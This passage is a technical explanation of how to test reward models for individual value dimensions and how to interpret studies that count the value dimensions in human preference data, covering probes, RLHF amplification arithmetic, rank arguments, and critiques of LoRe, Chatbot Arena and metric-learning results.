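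On the easy harmlessness task, the probe reached 90.9% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on many comparisons, and 80.4% for a baseline built on the same Llama model. For another reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, it reached only 54.5%, compared with 68.7% for the Gemma-2-2B baseline. RM-Gemma-2B scored 45.5% on the hard version. Its two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the probe had classified every response as harmful in the easy version and every response as harmless in the hard one, so the probe probably had no usable signal.

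High scores also need scrutiny. Several quite different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, probably because those percentages of the test responses had the most common label. A developer should compare a probe's accuracy with the score it would get by always predicting the most common label.

If a probe can detect harmlessness but the reward model's accuracy on the contrast set is near 50%, the network represents harmlessness but the score doesn't depend on it. A fairly small number of informative pairs might then be enough to correct the score, because training only has to connect it to something the network already computes. If the probe fails too, the developer may need many more pairs or a different base model. Running the probe on the original language model would show whether reward training had added the information or destroyed it.

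A probe can't show which way a reward model's preference goes. A model that favours harmful responses could do as well on MRMBench as one that favours harmless ones, since both would have to distinguish the two kinds of response. The contrast set is still necessary to test the direction of the preference.

Wang and colleagues report that a reward model's MRMBench results predict the quality of a language model trained with it. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, used each to train a language model, and found correlations above 0.8 on every dimension. But the reward models differed mainly in their amount of training data, and more data would tend to improve both the MRMBench results and the language models. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the probe for one dimension predicts behaviour on that dimension in particular.

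They also found that no reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. *RMB* (2024), another benchmark, found that among strong reward models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model does on any one dimension.

### Whether the dimension matters in use

Some developers may reasonably doubt that this testing is worthwhile. If the language model never produces harmful responses during training, the reward model's weight on harm can't affect which responses the language model learns to give. RLHF also normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should keep harmful responses rare if they were rare to begin with.

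How far this argument goes depends on the difference between "rare" and "never". Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the language model that RLHF aims at:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 1% of responses to some prompt are harmful, and the reward model mistakenly scores each of them 5 points above the harmless ones. With β = 1, the odds of a harmful response rise by a factor of about 148, so harmful responses make up 60% of the total. With β = 0.2, their share rises to only 2.7%. If the original probability is zero, it stays at zero for any β.

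The formula describes the ideal result, and actual training might never produce a very rare response. But a dimension that looked constant in a sample of a few hundred responses can still vary often enough to affect training. A strong penalty limits the damage but also limits the improvements the developer wanted.

Experiments also suggest that training shifts a language model towards responses that reward models score less reliably. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarisation model with RLHF, the reward models' rankings of its responses increasingly diverged, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. They point out that this penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, which may not be close to the responses that annotators compared. The experiments measured overall disagreement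 between reward models and did not isolate a dimension that was constant in training.

New prompts can have the same effect without any further training. A language model that never gave dangerous instructions during development may do so when a user finds a wording that nobody tried. The reward model will rank those responses only if the developer uses it to choose among responses in the finished product or includes the prompts in a later round of training. Developers also often download a reward model that someone else trained, as Puri and Prakash note. A dimension that never varied in the original language model's responses may then vary a great deal in the next model's.

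A developer can therefore ignore the dimension only while the responses the reward model ranks don't differ on it. To check this, they could sample several responses per prompt at regular intervals during RLHF, including for dangerous and borderline prompts, and score them as in the audit. If the responses begin to differ, the developer can use the contrast set to test whether the reward model gives higher scores to responses that are better on that dimension.

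Wang and colleagues tested an automatic safeguard. For each of their six dimensions, they clustered the internal representations of labelled responses, and during RLHF they skipped any response that was far from every cluster. The resulting language model won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with about 57% for ordinary RLHF and 54% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. The win rates come from one training run. The method may catch responses unlike anything in the labelled data, but it would not skip a harmful response close to the "harmful" cluster, even if the reward model rewarded harm instead of penalizing it.

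## Reading the number of value dimensions found in preference data

Some studies of preference data report that a few dimensions account for most of people's choices. The number of dimensions found depends on which responses people compared, so a narrow set of responses can make human preferences look simpler than they are. A developer who takes the number as a count of what people care about might then audit datasets only for those dimensions.

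### What different methods count

Researchers use factor analysis and principal component analysis (PCA) to look for a few underlying dimensions that reproduce most of the variation in a table of numbers. If the table has a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, the dimensions describe how people's choices differ.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied PCA to a different table, made up of about 550,000 differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses. Their components therefore describe how the responses differ. Reversing every annotator's choices would flip the sign of each difference but leave the components unchanged. Luo and colleagues used the components as separate reward models and combined them to fit particular tastes, such as humour or scientific rigour.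 Using more than 100 components brought little improvement. With a small Gemma model, the combined components predicted 90% of choices correctly, while random directions combined in the same way predicted 85%. The figure of 100 is therefore weak evidence of how many values people have.

Researchers who build a low-rank reward model choose the number of dimensions themselves. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user their own weights on a few reward functions that all users share. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) also imposes a low rank, and cites Bose and colleagues among the evidence that a few factors govern how preferences vary. High accuracy from a model with few functions would be some evidence that few are enough. But Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code added brackets and quotation marks to the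 rejected responses only, so a model could pick the winner without considering what either response said. All the shared reward functions converged on this difference. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than that of the starting reward model.

The count also depends on whether weights can be negative. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs one function for people who like humour and another for people who dislike it. On artificial data with strong disagreements, Eldagla and colleagues' method, which allows negative weights, reached 89% accuracy with a single function. LoRe needed two functions to do as well and performed at chance with one.

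### The rank argument

Suppose choices follow the linear Bradley–Terry model, but each annotator has their own weights. Let W be a matrix with a row of weights for each annotator, and D a matrix with a row of within-pair differences for each pair. Both have one column per value dimension. The log-odds that an annotator prefers the first response in a pair is the difference between the two scores, which is the annotator's row of W multiplied by the pair's row of D. The full table of log-odds is therefore

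L = W·Dᵀ

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. (Counting columns gives the same number.) Every column of L is a combination of the columns of W, and every row of L is a combination of the rows of Dᵀ, so

rank(L) ≤ min(rank(W), rank(D))

If the responses differ in only two independent ways, L has rank at most two, no matter how many annotators there are or how much they disagree about other things.

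In the example below, four annotators disagree about detail, warmth and religious tone, but the pairs differ only in detail and warmth. The last three columns show the log-odds of choosing the first response.

| Annotator | Weights on detail, warmth, religious tone | Pair 1: one unit more detailed | Pair 2: one unit warmer | Pair 3: more detailed but colder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
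| Ben | 2, 1, −3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | −1, 1, 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Dan | 2, −1, 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The column for pair 3 is the column for pair 1 minus the column for pair 2, so the rank is two. Ana and Ben have opposite tastes in religion but identical log-odds on all three pairs. A researcher would find two dimensions, even though the weights have three. A fourth pair that differed by one unit of religious tone would have log-odds of 3, −3, 3 and 3, which would raise the rank to three.

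Real datasets contain choices instead of log-odds, and choices are partly random. Researchers therefore usually keep only the dimensions that explain a reasonable share of the variation or improve predictions, so they can also miss a dimension on which the responses differ slightly. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, each one's contribution to the variance of the log-odds is proportional to its average squared within-pair difference. Suppose three dimensions would contribute equally if the responses differed as much as they could on each, but the differences in religious tone are only a fifth that large. Religious tone then contributes 1/25 as much as each of the others, and two dimensions explain 98% of the variance. Keeping only those two would describe the dataset correctly but leave out a value that matters to the annotators.

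### Three reasons for a missing dimension

A dimension may be missing because the responses did not differ on it, because people agreed about it, or because people did not care about it.

A preference that all annotators share is easy to overlook. An analysis of how people differ usually starts by subtracting the average over all annotators from each annotator's value for a pair. If everyone gives harmlessness a weight of 3, it adds the same amount to every annotator's log-odds for a given pair, and the subtraction removes it. Harmlessness would then not appear in the analysis, even though the safer response would win 95% of pairs that differed only by one unit of harmlessness.

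Even without the subtraction, the rank doesn't show how many values annotators share. If all annotators put the same weights on five values, those values together contribute the same amount to a given pair's log-odds for every annotator. They therefore add at most one to the rank, as would any number of shared values.

Three measurements distinguish the reasons:

| Reason the dimension is missing | Within-pair differences | Average effect on choices | Variation in the effect between people |
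|---|---|---|---|
| Responses did not differ | none | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| People agreed | present | clear | close to zero |
| People did not care | present | close to zero | close to zero |

An audit of the responses gives the first measurement, and a regression of choices on the differences gives the second. The third requires several choices from the same person. Suppose people choose the safer response in 70% of similar pairs. Everyone might choose it 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always choose it and the rest never. One choice from each person can't distinguish these cases. If each person judges two such pairs, they choose the safer response both times or neither time in 58% of cases under the first explanation and in all cases under the second.

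Eldagla and colleagues predicted each person's choices with weights fitted to that person, and then with weights fitted to someone else. On their artificial data, a person's own weights were about 40 percentage points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, they were no more accurate than someone else's, even when the Community Alignment analysis was limited to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs. Weights shared by everyone did improve predictions, so this result looks like agreement between people.

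Range restriction probably doesn't fully explain the number of value dimensions found in Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues generated its responses to express different values. Their five-country survey found that preferences varied, so the method used to find the dimensions may have missed some real disagreement.

### Twenty-one preferences in Chatbot Arena

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 preferences capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. They started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and didn't end in a tie. They showed GPT-4o the question, both responses and the user's choice from each conversation, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons for the choice. GPT-4o gave 4,469 differently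 worded preferences, which it then grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the conversations. Clarity was the most common (48%), followed by thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

It isn't clear what the 89% is a percentage of. The paper's abstract refers to variation across individuals, but the study doesn't compare one person's choices with another's. Elsewhere the paper describes the figure as a share of the 4,469 preferences, but the published counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752, or 62%. Most plausibly, 89% of the reasons GPT-4o gave fall into the 21 categories, with repeated reasons counted each time.

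The 21 categories may not be independent dimensions. Thoroughness and conciseness, for example, could be opposite ends of one dimension, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not calculate a rank. The number also depends on the 1% threshold, which excludes a preference that applied to only 100 of the 18,319 conversations, however strongly people held it.

None of the 21 categories concerns safety or refusal, although refusal affected choices more than any other feature Movva and colleagues found in their Chatbot Arena data. Refusal may be missing because the request was only for stylistic reasons, or because GPT-4o put it under a category such as "follows instructions". A developer who used the list as an inventory of values would miss a very important one.

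To test the 21 categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of responses, told them which one had won, and asked them to select the reasons from a list. The list included GPT-4o's reason for that pair, reasons from the same category or topic, a random reason and "other reason(s)". People selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. They also selected other reasons from the same category more often than random ones, even when both came from the same topic. They chose "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this as evidence that the categories cover over 90% of human preferences.

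These results suggest that the categories plausibly describe the choices in Chatbot Arena and aren't specific to one topic. But every test used response pairs from the same dataset. If two responses to a question about grief were both secular, neither GPT-4o nor the raters could give religious tone as the reason for choosing between them. Dividing the pairs by topic doesn't change this. The raters were also explaining other people's choices from a list of suggestions, which made them less likely to think of a reason that wasn't listed.

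A better test would be to generate more varied responses to the same prompts, collect new choices, and repeat the procedure. If the list stayed at about 21, the original responses probably hadn't limited it. The nearest existing comparison suggests the responses matter, since Movva and colleagues found 13 features that predicted choices in PRISM and 29 in Community Alignment.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) also asked a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, then condensed the reasons into named dimensions. For chatbot responses, 15 such dimensions covered only 6.2% of the variation in the embeddings, while the best possible 15 directions would have covered about 43%. The 6.2% is compatible with the 89% because it is a share of the variation between responses, while the 89% is a share of reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the 6.2%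 for two responses drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the variation may come from differences in subject that annotators would never see within a pair.

The share of variation that dimensions cover is also a poor guide to how well they predict choices. For moral dilemmas, ten named dimensions covered 15% of the variation and the best ten directions covered about 26%, but the named dimensions predicted the choices of 450 people at least as well.

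### Many people with a few comparisons each

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that in one common model, having many annotators can't make up for having few comparisons from each, though researchers often hope it will. In this model, responses are points in a space with d dimensions, and each person has an ideal response and prefers whichever response is closer to it. People have different ideals but share a metric, a rule for measuring distance that determines how much each dimension counts.

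The theorem covers responses in general position, which roughly means that no special pattern connects them. If each person makes at most d comparisons, every metric fits the data perfectly. This remains true with infinitely many people, even if they report exactly how much they prefer one response to the other. So the data can't show whether the metric gives nearly all the weight to two dimensions or weights all of them equally.

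The simplest case has one dimension, two responses at positions 0 and 1, and a person whose ideal is at u. The metric is a single positive number M, and the difference between the squared distances is

M(1 − u)² − Mu² = M(1 − 2u)

If the person reports a difference of −1, M could be 1 with an ideal at 1, 2 with an ideal at 0.75, or 0.5 with an ideal at 1.5. Asking another person adds an answer but also another unknown ideal, so M remains undetermined. With d dimensions, each person's ideal has d unknown coordinates, which can be chosen to fit d answers under any metric.

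Reward model embeddings often have 4,096 dimensions, while the median Community Alignment annotator provided about 200 pairs. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model with one set of weights for everyone, because a new annotator adds no unknowns to that model. It matters for researchers who want to learn a shared structure and individual ideals at the same time.

Restricting the responses can help. If they all lie in a subspace with r dimensions and vary enough within it, r(r + 1)/2 people giving r + 1 exact answers each are enough to recover the metric on that subspace. For two dimensions, three people giving three answers each are enough. But the answers give no information about the metric outside the subspace. Wang and colleagues show that a person whose ideal lies outside it answers exactly like someone with a "phantom" ideal inside it. For example, a devout person who compares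 only secular responses can look just like someone who wants a secular response.

Researchers can recover the whole metric by combining results from several subspaces. With ten dimensions and responses that vary along only one line at a time, they need at least 55 lines. Wang and colleagues simulated noisy choices with 60 people per line and four comparisons per person. The error fell as they added lines, and the estimates became useful once there were more lines than the minimum. A developer who instead varied two named dimensions at a time would need all 45 pairs, because the interaction between two dimensions remains unknown if they never vary together.

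### How to report a small number

A researcher who finds few dimensions should report where the responses came from, how widely they differed on each dimension measured, and whether the number describes shared preferences or disagreements. In the example with Ana and Ben, the researcher could accurately write, "Among responses that differed in detail and warmth but not in religious tone, we found two dimensions of disagreement." The report should also describe the annotators, because similar annotators restrict W just as similar responses restrict D.

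Where the range of responses was narrow, the number of dimensions found is a lower bound on how many people disagree about, provided the dimensions found are real and distinct. Formatting errors like the one in LoRe's code can add a false dimension, and forbidding negative weights can cause one disagreement to be counted twice.

Finding a small number of value dimensions is better evidence about people when the responses varied in many more ways than the choices did. Suppose an audit finds that responses differ widely and independently on 12 dimensions, and an analysis of the choices finds disagreement on three. The range of responses didn't limit the result to three. Either people agree on or don't care about the other nine, or there were too few choices to detect the disagreement. A researcher can check the second possibility by adding an artificial disagreement of realistic size on one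 of the nine, as Eldagla and colleagues did in PRISM, and seeing whether the analysis finds it. If the responses had differed on only three dimensions, finding disagreement on all three would be no evidence that people agree on a fourth.
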